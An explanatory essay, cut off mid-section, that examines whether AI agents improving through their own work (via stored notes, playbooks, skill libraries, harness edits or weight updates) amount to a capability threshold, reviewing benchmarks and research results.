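# Is an AI agent that improves through its own work, without new prompts or model releases, a meaningful capability threshold?

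## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model issues an action, such as opening a file or querying a database, receives the result, and chooses its next action, until it finishes the job. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Most agents start each job with the same model and instructions as the last. Some researchers and companies expect agents that get better by working, without new instructions or a new model, and hold that such agents would differ in kind from today's. Others see a difference of degree, or think that ordinary progress in models will make the ability unnecessary. Settling this disagreement requires defining "gets better by working" precisely enough that a test could show the claim to be false. It also requires defining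 "threshold", which people in this debate use to mean at least three different things.

### Why the thousandth job starts like the first

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. They hold whatever the model can recall or do unaided, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights, because developers adjust them in big chunks before release and then freeze them.

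Anything else the model draws on must pass through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, its flagship models can hold a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A model often does better at a task when its window contains worked examples or corrections. This improvement, called in-context learning (ICL), is real, but it depends on the text staying in the window.

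The harness consists of the instructions, tools and code that turn the model into an agent. It also manages sessions. A session is one run of the agent, though Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word for the complete log of that run. The log can grow much longer than the context window, so the harness has to select what goes into the window, often by replacing old material with a summary. When a new session begins, the window holds only the standing instructions and the new job, unless someone has built a way to carry more across.

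So the agent has the same weights, harness and opening text on its thousandth job as on its first. Its results still vary, because models choose their words partly at random, but they vary around the same level. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that the results of an agent without memory stayed flat over repeated trials, apart from this random variation. Letting the agent keep a record of its experience raised its single-attempt success rate by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 7.2.

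Such records are the usual way to carry something across. The agent writes a note on Tuesday, and on Thursday the harness inserts the note into a fresh window. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, puts this and retraining into one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for whatever the harness stores outside them, *e* for the experience available at step *n*, and *U* for the procedure that turns experience into an update. For an ordinary agent, *U* leaves θ and *s* unchanged at every step. Keeping notes changes *s*, and further training changes θ. The formula doesn't require the new state to be better than the old one or specify who runs *U*, and most of the difficulty in testing the claim comes from these two gaps.

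### How the question became prominent

Researchers have worked for decades on continual learning, the ability to improve over a sequence of tasks while keeping what was learned before. A long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. The wider debate about agents grew in June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a huge problem for language models. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed some months later. Leading people at Anthropic disagreed. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the problem might be easier than it looks, and that the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026.

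By mid-2026, learning from use had attracted investment. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, an issue of the Gradient Flow newsletter, counted more than 20 startups with some form of it at the core of their business. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has cofounded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Others doubt that this missing ability matters much. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models would transform the world without it.

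### Four conditions

Definitions of the ability tend to pack several claims into one phrase. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026), for instance, describes a model that improves its capabilities autonomously during deployment, "without manual intervention". Unpacked, the claim has four parts:

1. The agent's performance rises on comparable work.
2. The rise lasts beyond the session in which it began.
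3. The agent's own work caused it.
4. No person supplied a new prompt or a new model.

An agent that meets all four shows on-the-job improvement. An agent can fail any one of them while meeting, or seeming to meet, the other three. For example, an agent might reconcile a company's invoices by matching each one to a purchase order and a delivery record, checking the amounts, and either approving the payment or flagging a problem. It might handle 82 of 100 invoices correctly on day 1 and 94 of 100 on day 200 (these numbers are invented). That improvement looks like learning but may not be.

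**Performance.** Suppose that over 200 days the agent fills a large file with notes about suppliers. The notes persist, they came from its own work, and nobody edited them, but the agent still gets 82 right. Because an agent can store more without improving, *Continual Learning Exam* does not accept stored state as proof that it has become more capable. Notes can also do harm. Mint's *How to handle an AI agent that outgrows its mandate* describes agents that apply one client's rule to another, or default to the cheapest vendor because somebody once mentioned a budget.

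The score also has to cover the whole job. If the agent learns to handle credit notes on day 150 but starts mishandling foreign-currency invoices it used to get right, a test made up of credit notes will show only the improvement. In the talk *Continual Learning for AI Agents*, Soheil Feizi (2026), the founder of a company that sells such systems, formally requires an update to raise the score on the new case without lowering it on any earlier one.

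**Duration.** Suppose that the agent works through 300 invoices in one long session. By the fortieth, its context window contains several cases in which a certain supplier printed the order number in the footer, and its accuracy climbs all afternoon. The next morning it opens a new session and misses the footer again. The improvement was in-context learning (ICL), but a tester who scored only the afternoon's work would have reported lasting learning. A tester can check for this quickly by scoring the first few invoices in a new session. Some harnesses keep a single session going indefinitely by summarising it as it grows. For those, a better test is whether the agent still applies the lesson after the original text has left the window.

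**Cause.** The score may have risen from 82 to 94 and stayed there because the company's largest supplier switched to a standard electronic form in the fourth month. Any agent would do well on those invoices. A comparison with day 1 cannot reveal this, so the test needs a stateless control, which is the same agent given the same task with no access to its earlier experience. If the control scores 93 on the day-200 invoices, the gain (the score with experience minus the control's score) is one point, not the twelve shown on the chart. On 100 invoices, a one-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance, which will often move such a score by four points.

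The scores can also hide improvement. If the work gets harder, the agent might learn a lot and still score 82 on both dates, while the control scores 70 on the later batch. This is why the first condition has to require comparable work.

**Human supply.** The most awkward failures are those in which the agent's mistakes led to a real and lasting improvement, but through a person's work. For example, on day 60 an accountant reads the error log and writes a paragraph on how to treat partial deliveries. If the paragraph goes into the agent's notes file, the stateless control will lack it, and the agent's measured gain will include the accountant's work. Or the vendor retrains the model every few months on logs from its customers. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) draws this as a sawtooth and contrasts it with a learner that decides for itself when and how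 to update. Comparing only day 1 with day 200 would not distinguish the two.

Ruling out all human input would be too strict. When the accountant rejects a match and tells the agent that the document is a credit note, that correction is part of the job, and human clerks learn from such corrections constantly. A workable rule is to count feedback given during a task as experience, and text that a person writes to guide future tasks as a prompt change, though some cases will be hard to classify.

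Approval is another hard case. In a demonstration that Feizi describes, one round of automated optimisation raised a fictional support agent's score from 87% to 97%. No person wrote the change, but a person started the optimiser, and the system delivers its updates for human review. This arguably satisfies the fourth condition, but it falls short of the self-directed improvement many people have in mind, in which the agent finds the fault, chooses the change and decides to keep it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) bases its definition more on where the autonomy lies than on which algorithm does the updating. Self-direction is best treated as a further claim that needs its own evidence, because an agent can improve on the job without it.

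### What recursive self-improvement adds

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. An invoice agent could meet all four conditions without any recursive self-improvement, since getting better at invoices does not produce a better model. AI can also speed up AI research without any deployed agent improving through its own work. Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as AI took on more of the development work. Customers receive those gains as new releases, which the fourth condition excludes. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important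 stages of training. *Continual Learning Exam* applies the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, to any retained change that improves how later improvements come about. By that standard, an invoice agent that found a better way to decide what to write down would show a small degree of recursive self-improvement.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

Suppose an agent does meet the four conditions. Whether it has crossed a threshold depends on what the speaker means.

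People often use "threshold" to mean a jump in a measured curve. Establishing such a jump takes a lot of work, as a recent example shows. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to the history of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted later data. On three measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, a single straight line fitted best. Even for the first three, Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, because other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well and developers had made several changes to how they built models within the same few months.

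A similar claim about on-the-job improvement would need dated scores for many agents, from before and after the ability appeared. A chart of one invoice agent's rising scores, however steep, shows that the agent learned, but not whether the field's rate of progress changed.

Other people use "threshold" to mean an ability that some class of work requires. The software engineer Andrej Karpathy had something like this in mind in an October 2025 interview, quoted in Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, when he compared an agent to an employee or intern and said that agents could not yet do that work. A threshold in this sense does not require a sudden jump in ability. If a company will let an agent pay invoices unattended once it makes fewer than one error in 200, a slow, steady decline in errors will eventually be enough for the agent to take over the job. Evidence for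 the claim has to show work at which a stateless agent keeps failing, even with the best available model, a careful brief and all the relevant documents, but at which the same agent succeeds with experience. The claim would still fail if next year's model could do the work on its first day, because learning on the job would then have been a substitute for a better model rather than a requirement.

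In the last sense, a threshold triggers duties under a law or a company's own safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, defines a point of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and TheZvi, in *AI #193*, quotes a warning in the company's stock-market filing that it may soon reach that point. That trigger concerns AI research, but a rule-maker could write one for agents that change after release. The case for it would rest on risk, and above all on whether tests run before release still describe the agent in use. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that such tests may no longer describe models that keep learning. The trigger would not require a jump or a newly possible job. An invoice agent whose notes had led it to approve payments it once flagged would fail the first of the four conditions, but its owner would still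 have good reason to test it again.

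## Finding what changed: notes, retrieved memory, skills and harness code

Suppose the invoice agent really has improved, and the vendor can show that the model's weights are the same as on day 1. The improvement must then be in *s*, the text and code that the harness keeps outside the model. An investigator can read all of it, so it is easier to search than the weights. For each item, the investigator needs to know who wrote it, when the model reads it, and whether it contains a lesson or only a record.

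### One invoice error, three repairs

A company orders 100 chairs. The supplier ships 60 and sends an invoice for 60. The agent compares the invoice with the purchase order, finds the amount far too low, and flags a problem. It should have compared the invoice with the delivery record and approved the payment, so an accountant overrules it. (This case is invented too.)

In prompt engineering, a person does the learning, like the accountant who read the error log and wrote a paragraph on partial deliveries. This often works well, but the agent will repeat the error until someone studies the failures and edits the prompt, as Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) makes the same point about harnesses in general, which still take human expertise to improve in each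 new domain.

With plain retrieval, the harness instead stores the chair invoice with its correction, looks up similar cases when a new invoice arrives, and puts them in the context window. If the same supplier sends another short shipment of chairs, the model will probably copy the earlier treatment. If a different supplier sends half an order of cement, the search may miss the chair case. Even if the search finds it, the model still has to work out each time what the chair and cement orders have in common.

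The third repair is to draw the lesson once, after the job, and store the rule "when a delivery is partial, check the invoice against the delivery record." This rule covers the cement case but may be too broad, since some contracts forbid partial deliveries. A sloppier version ("approve invoices that come in below the order") would be worse than no note.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from an IBM product. An expense-claim assistant tried to submit a receipt in the HEIC photo format before converting it, and so called the submission tool twice. From that run, the system created a guideline to convert unsupported receipts first. When another employee's claim included a TIFF file, the assistant retrieved the guideline, converted the file and submitted once. This is a single example with no control, but the assistant applied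 the guideline to a file type that the first job had not involved.

### Keeping the whole history

The simplest memory is a complete log. The harness appends a raw record of every job, and the model reads the whole log at the start of the next job. The log can outgrow the context window, and *Context Engineering* (2026) cites tests of 18 models in which the usable window was much smaller than the advertised one. If the harness then summarises the log, the summary might keep the fact that the agent handled some furniture invoices but lose the point about partial deliveries.

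Putting logs of past runs in the model's context is crude but hard to beat while the logs still fit. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared such logs with several methods that distil lessons from the same runs, and found that the lessons seldom did clearly better. Adding the logs to the context raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on simulated household tasks from 54% to 90%.

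Fetching only a few raw records is riskier. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent shown similar past runs solved 39.4% of a set of planning puzzles, against 62.8% with no memory. A likely reason is that agents follow a retrieved example closely even when it doesn't fit the task, a tendency Fang and colleagues infer from earlier experiments.

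### A notepad that the model rewrites

A notepad saves space by keeping lessons in one document, which the model rewrites after each job. The harness puts that document in the context window for the next job. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a 2025 system, works this way.

In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), such a notepad grew to 18,282 tokens over 60 updates on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. At the next update, the model replaced the whole document with 122 tokens, and the agent's score fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes.

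Slow damage is harder to spot than a collapse like that. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let agents freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps of grid puzzles. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. Two other models also peaked, then finished at or below their starting level. So a vendor's demonstration after a few dozen jobs and an audit after several hundred could both be accurate and reach opposite conclusions.

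Most of the harm comes from rewriting the notes. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% on the puzzles when it had to edit its notes in place, 64.0% when it could add and delete entries but not edit them, and 76.6% when the harness simply kept the raw records. An edit tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson holds, and the next edit starts from the damaged version. For example, the invoice agent's note might shrink from "for partial deliveries, check against the delivery record" to "check against the delivery record", and the agent would then stop comparing prices with the order. One bad entry can do a lot of harm. In an online-shopping test, a single stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and deleting that workflow raised the pass rate.

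### Extracted facts: Mem0

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) stores many small facts instead of one document. It is meant for assistants that talk with the same person over weeks. After each exchange, a language model (GPT-4o-mini in their tests) reads the two new messages, a running summary and the last ten messages, and extracts facts worth keeping. The system turns each fact into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together, and retrieves the ten nearest stored facts. The model then adds the new fact, updates an old one, deletes one that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing. When a question comes in, a similar search finds the *k* closest facts and adds them to the context window, a method called top-*k* retrieval.

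Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on questions about long conversations, which might depend on details such as whether a user is vegetarian. These questions test recall, and a system can answer them correctly without getting better at any job. From the chair invoice, Mem0 would probably store the fact that the supplier shipped 60 of 100 chairs, which is true but wouldn't help with an invoice for cement.

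Top-*k* retrieval also has its own problems. If an agent records the same lesson after five jobs, the copies fill the available places and push out other notes. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a week of wordy tool logs can likewise outrank a one-line preference, such as always targeting Java 11, that a user stated months before. The preference is still in the store, but the search no longer returns it. A fact also goes stale unnoticed if the world changes and no later message contradicts it.

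### Playbooks: ACE and ALTK-Evolve

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) in October 2025 to keep the notepad from collapsing. It stores lessons as separate bullets in a playbook that the model reads on every job. Each bullet has an identifier and counts of how often it helped and how often it misled. The same model plays three roles. As Generator, it attempts the job and marks the bullets it found useful or misleading. As Reflector, it reads the record of the attempt and draws lessons. As Curator, it turns those lessons into a few new bullets. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and prunes near-duplicates, so no single step can erase the rest of the playbook.

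With DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, the agent averaged 42.4% without ACE. After ACE had worked through training tasks, the agent averaged 59.4% if the correct answers were available during training and 57.2% if they weren't. The run most relevant to on-the-job improvement started with an empty playbook and updated it after each test task, so every task was new to the agent. That run averaged 56.1%. The main online result, 59.5%, includes a warm-up on training tasks. ACE needs some sign of whether a job went well. When labelling items in financial filings with no correct answers to learn from, it scored 67.3%, compared with 70.7% for the plain model.

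Later work has found weak points. *Combee* (2026) reports that when the Curator handles many lessons at once, it tends to keep generic ones despite instructions to keep specific ones. *RIZZ* (2026) splits the playbook by task type, because a rule that helps with one type can hurt another. In the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, seven memory systems, including ACE and Mem0, each fell from their peak performance in at least one setting.

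IBM's open-source ALTK-Evolve extracts guidance from finished runs and adds a search step that retrieves what is relevant when a new task begins. The underlying design, by Fang and colleagues, produces three kinds of tip. Strategy tips come from clean successes (check that a payment method exists before checkout); recovery tips come from failures that the agent repaired (if checkout fails for lack of a payment method, add one and retry); and optimisation tips come from inefficient successes (empty the cart with one call, not item by item). IBM reported that the guidance raised scenario completion on AppWorld by 8.9 points overall and by 14.2 on the hardest tasks. This measure counts a scenario only if the agent completes every variant of the task.

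In November 2026, Jayaram and colleagues published a fuller test on six models, each of which extracted its own lessons. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 training runs, and the system merged them into 191 guidelines. When the model was given all 191, its task completion rose from 79.8% to 89.3%. A digest of twelve rules raised it by only 2.9 points, because most of the benefit came from lessons that had appeared only once. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with its full set, and to 55.4% with about 29 selected guidelines. GLM-5 didn't improve, and GPT-5.5, already at 92.3%, gained about as much as chance could explain.

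The pattern across difficulty levels also changed. In this test, the capable models tended to gain most on medium tasks, and the weak model still failed nearly all of the hardest scenarios. Jayaram and colleagues advise teams to expect memory to help with tasks a model almost completes, not with tasks it can't do at all. If that holds up, it counts against the idea that such notes let agents do new kinds of work, though Claude Opus 4.6 did gain about ten points on the hardest tasks of a tougher test set.

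In one failure, the agent followed a faulty rule that several runs had independently produced. Many of AppWorld's services return long lists a page at a time, and the rule was to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first page of five items for the last and stopped. ALTK-Evolve counts how many lessons support a guideline, which measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is right. The system also has no check for stale or harmful rules, and Jayaram and colleagues would not run such a loop unattended without one.

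### Skill libraries: EvoLib

A skill is a lesson that the agent can reuse directly, such as a function or a written procedure. EvoLib, from Microsoft Research, builds a library of skills and short written insights while it works. *EvoLib* explains that distilling experience helps because a raw archive soon grows too large to search well.

For each task, the agent draws up to ten skills and ten insights from the library, makes an attempt, scores it and extracts new entries. If a new entry does much the same thing as an old one, the model merges them. In one case, it merged a function that checked the number of columns in a table and another that checked the number of categories into a general table checker.

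Every entry has a weight, which determines how often the agent draws it. The weight depends on a comparison that Xu and colleagues call future information gain:

$$\text{FutureIG}(z) = \log \bar{S}_{\text{with } z} - \log \bar{S}_{\text{without } z}$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the average score of attempts made with or without entry *z* in the context window. EvoLib averages this quantity over the tasks on which the agent has used the entry. For skills it adds a second term, which is higher if the attempt that produced the skill scored better than the agent's other attempts at the same task. An entry that misleads the agent loses weight and drops out of use without anyone deleting it. The comparison is close to a stateless control for a single note, except that the agent scores its own attempts.

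Xu and colleagues tested EvoLib on streams in which the agent met each task once. With o4-mini, success rose from 62.8% to 72.8% on 60 planning puzzles and from 53.3% to 57.4% on 90 simulated science tasks, averaged over three runs. The science gain amounts to fewer than four tasks. The rise was larger in competition mathematics, from 57.0% to 77.4%, but there the agent made repeated passes over the same problems, and picking the best of many independent attempts gave 74.2%. The o4-mini version used was from April 2025, a year before the paper, and a current model might need the library less or use it better.

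Skills can overgeneralise like any other lesson, and a faulty function repeats its mistake exactly. Attempts to prevent this have drawbacks. *FlowEvo* (2026) asks the model for three to five rules after a successful run and forbids object names, place names and numbers. That should stop the agent from memorising one case, but in invoice work a useful rule sometimes needs a number (for example, this supplier may overcharge by 2% for freight). *VisualEvolve* (2026) saves a copy of the library after every round and keeps whichever copy does best on a fixed set of validation tasks. This sensibly guards against notes that improve and then get worse, provided that the validation tasks still resemble the work.

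### Changing the harness code

Some systems edit the harness code itself, which controls what information is fetched, which tools the model can use and what is checked before an action goes through. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent has access to every earlier version of the harness, with its scores and the records of its runs. The agent chooses what to read, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the code. For the chair invoice, it might add a step that fetches the delivery record before the model receives the invoice. That step then runs on every job, even when the model would not have fetched the record on its own.

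A small change to retrieval or memory code can alter behaviour many steps later, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating each such edit like a change to safety-critical code. An edit may also help only with the tasks that prompted it. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues that found limited gains on held-out tasks and a risk of overstating progress when the same tasks are used for search and evaluation. *HarnessCompass* (2026) restricts what the editing agent can change so that its edits carry over to other tasks.

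It matters which model edits the harness and when. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness relied on a stronger coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6. In Self-Harness, it says, one fixed model improves its own harness, and an edit is accepted only if scores don't drop. Many of these searches run on a set of tasks chosen beforehand. Test-Time Harness Evolution, which *RRSI* (2026) describes, edits the harness during use and keeps the chosen version for later inputs, which is much closer to learning on the job. Work in this area is moving fast, and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (November 2026) cites at least six systems of this general kind posted since August.

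### Is a self-written playbook a new prompt?

The claim under test rules out new prompts, but a playbook looks a lot like one. It is text that the model reads before each job, and it changes what the agent does. In its setup for ACE, *AgentStream* (2026) puts the playbook in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer normally writes.

One view is that ACE is automated prompt engineering, which is useful but not a new kind of ability. People who hold this view can point out that the model receives the same words whether an accountant or the Curator wrote them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose using the same machinery to optimise system prompts before release and agent memory afterwards. People also wrote the instructions for the Reflector and the Curator, so the agent learns only in the way those instructions allow.

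With fixed weights, anything an agent learns has to reach the model as text in the context window or act through the harness. If all new text counted as a new prompt, an agent that keeps notes could never qualify as improving without new prompts, whatever an experiment showed. The condition of no new prompts is meant to exclude improvement that depends on a person studying the failures and writing down what to do. A playbook the agent writes itself doesn't involve that work, so it shouldn't count as a new prompt.

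So the better answer is no, with two conditions. A change counts as on-the-job improvement if the agent made it from its own work and it raises the agent's score on tasks other than the ones it learned from. The accountant's paragraph fails the first condition because the agent didn't write it, and a stored answer to the chair invoice fails the second if it helps only when the same invoice comes back. ACE's run from an empty playbook meets both, since one model played all three roles and every test task was new. The version that studies training tasks before release also does better on new tasks, but a developer chose the training tasks and ran the process, so it is closer to automated prompt engineering. When a stronger model rewrites a weaker agent's harness, the change fails the first condition because the lessons came from the stronger model, even though no person wrote them.

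When both the agent and a person contributed to a change, their contributions need to be separated. The agent wrote the faulty rule about pages, but a person found the fault and reworded the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page comes back empty. Task completion on the hardest tier then rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, and the person deserves most of the credit for that.

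Applying the rule requires a record of who wrote what, because users, other agents and the company may write to the same store. Such records are easy to lose, and IBM's pipeline at one point silently dropped the tag that showed how a guideline had been generated. The store may also be empty. An early 50-task trial of memory in CUGA, another IBM agent, found no significant effect, and the team later discovered that a bug had kept the agent from saving anything. An investigator should therefore first check that the store has grown, then sort the entries by author, switch off the ones the agent wrote and run the same tasks again. If the score doesn't fall, the improvement came from somewhere else.

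## Finding what changed: the model's weights

If the invoice agent still scores 94 with its notes switched off, the weights are the next place to look. A vendor can check whether they changed by comparing the model files from day 1 and day 200. Working out what the change did is harder, because the file consists of billions of numbers, not readable rules such as "check partial deliveries against the delivery record". An investigator therefore has to rely on training records and tests of the model's behaviour.

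### From a finished job to new weights

The harness first saves a trajectory, the full record of a run. The run then needs a verdict, which could be a reward (say, 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one) or a correction in words, like the accountant's. A training program uses the trajectory and the verdict to calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would make a better decision more likely, then moves each weight a small step in that direction. This is called gradient descent. The vendor should then test the new weights on both old and new cases, and load them into the agent only if they pass.

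Many systems leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on instead. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where the model has a large grid of weights *W*, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds nearly 17 million weights. With an inner width of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000. Such an add-on takes little compute to train and little space to store, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

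### How new training erases old lessons

A toy model shows how catastrophic forgetting happens. It decides whether to flag an invoice from two facts: whether the amount differs from the order (*a*) and whether the delivery record supports the amount (*b*). Each fact is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model computes

$$\text{score} = w_a a + w_b b$$

and flags the invoice if the score is above zero. At first $w_a = 1$ and $w_b = 0$, so it flags every mismatch, including the chair invoice, for which both facts are 1.

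Now we train the model on the chair invoice alone until that invoice scores −1. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount, because both facts are 1, and they end at 0 and −1. The model now correctly approves the chair invoice. But it also approves an invoice with a wrong amount and no delivery record to support it, which now scores 0 instead of 1. The training included no invoices of that kind, but it undid what the model had learned about them because both cases depend on $w_a$.

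Replay prevents this by mixing old examples into the new training. If the toy model trains on both invoices, its weights settle at 1 and −2, and it gets both right. But the stock of old examples grows as the model has more to retain. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that replay is increasingly hard to get right because modern language models go through many rounds of training.

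A sparse update changes only a few weights. If training may change only $w_b$, the toy model again ends at 1 and −2, this time without using the old invoice. In a real model, it is hard to know which weights to leave alone. Lin and colleagues used a model with a memory layer of a million slots, only a few of which the model looks up for each token. Their method counts how often a new piece of text uses each slot, compares that with the slot's use on ordinary training text, and updates only the slots most specific to the new text (500 of them in the main test).

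Researchers trained a model of 1.3 billion weights on a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts, then tested it on separate general questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with sparse updates, which taught the new facts at least as well. The LoRA result is a warning that training only a small add-on can still greatly lower a model's score on other questions, because the add-on can change the model's output on every input.

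The model in that experiment had its memory layer from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that are already trained and again reports little forgetting. Changing all the weights instead taught the model little and badly damaged its mathematical reasoning. Both tests mostly concern facts, which an agent could look up, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. They ultimately want agents that get better at tasks such as coding, where it is unclear what a search should retrieve.

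### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation starts from in-context learning. The model approves the chair invoice when the accountant's remark is in its context window, but otherwise flags a problem. Self-distillation trains the model without the remark (the student) to answer as the same model does with it (the teacher). *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes this as "compiling away" the need for feedback when the model is in use.

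Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

Here *x* is the task, *c* is an expert's example of how to do it, and *y* is an answer that the student writes. The two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to that answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Training makes an answer less likely if the student favours it more than the teacher does, and more likely in the opposite case. The loss reaches zero when the example no longer makes any difference to what the model writes. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues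 got the best results with the divergence taken in the other direction.)

This causes less forgetting than copying the expert's answers because the student trains on answers it would give itself, and the teacher, being the same model, stays close to how the student already writes. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of tasks unaided and all of them as the teacher, with the relevant example in view. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to copy the examples.

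In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights learned tool use, science questions and medical questions one after another. It kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary copying, each skill decayed as soon as training on the next one began. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. With self-distillation, it answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for ordinary training and 91% for a model that was always given the right article to read. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed aid that year, the scores were 98%, 80% and 100%, respectively.

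Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary training and four times as long, and it did not fully prevent forgetting. It also works only if the model is good at using examples. With self-distillation, a version with 3 billion weights did worse than with ordinary training, while one with 14 billion did seven points better. If the teacher misreads an example, the student learns the misreading. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that the method treats the teacher as the complete solution and so goes to an extreme in favoring plasticity (taking in new lessons) over stability (keeping old ones), and it proposes a milder update.

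Expert examples are scarce in ordinary work, but complaints and error messages are common. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave the teacher feedback on the student's own attempt. In one example, the model wrote a function to list the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher re-evaluated the attempt with this feedback in its context, and its predictions differed from the attempt at only a few tokens. Training could then concentrate on the part that set the end of the list, whereas a plain reward would have marked the whole answer wrong.

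On 131 programming problems, this raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a standard method that learns from rewards alone. The model's average on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4. The model practised on the same problems it was scored on, although the final check used more test cases, so the result is little evidence of how it would do on new problems. On science and tool-use questions it had not practised, its lead over the standard method was smaller, with 70.2% against 66.6%. Training eventually broke down when the teacher changed as fast as the student, and a slower-changing teacher fixed this.

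### Self-written lessons and training while reading

In the methods described so far, people decide what the model trains on, but in SEAL the model makes part of that decision. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model a passage and asked it to list the passage's implications. They used this list to train a LoRA add-on, then asked questions about the passage without showing it again. Lists that led to better answers served as examples for the next round, so the model got better at writing material it could learn from.

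The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on its own lists raised this to 39.7% at first, and to 47.0% after it had practised writing them. That was slightly above the 46.3% it reached with lists by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second test, on visual puzzles, the success rate was 72.5% with practice and 20% without. This test used only eight puzzles, which the team had chosen because the model could solve them with the right training.

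As SEAL learned one passage after another, its scores on earlier ones gradually fell. Evaluating each candidate list took 30 to 45 seconds, and the method needed a set of questions with known answers for every passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model could choose only training data and a few settings, which a fixed procedure then applied. The model could not change that procedure.

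Test-time training updates weights while the model is reading. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, the model predicts each next token of a long text, compares its predictions with the real tokens, and takes a training step after every thousand or so:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

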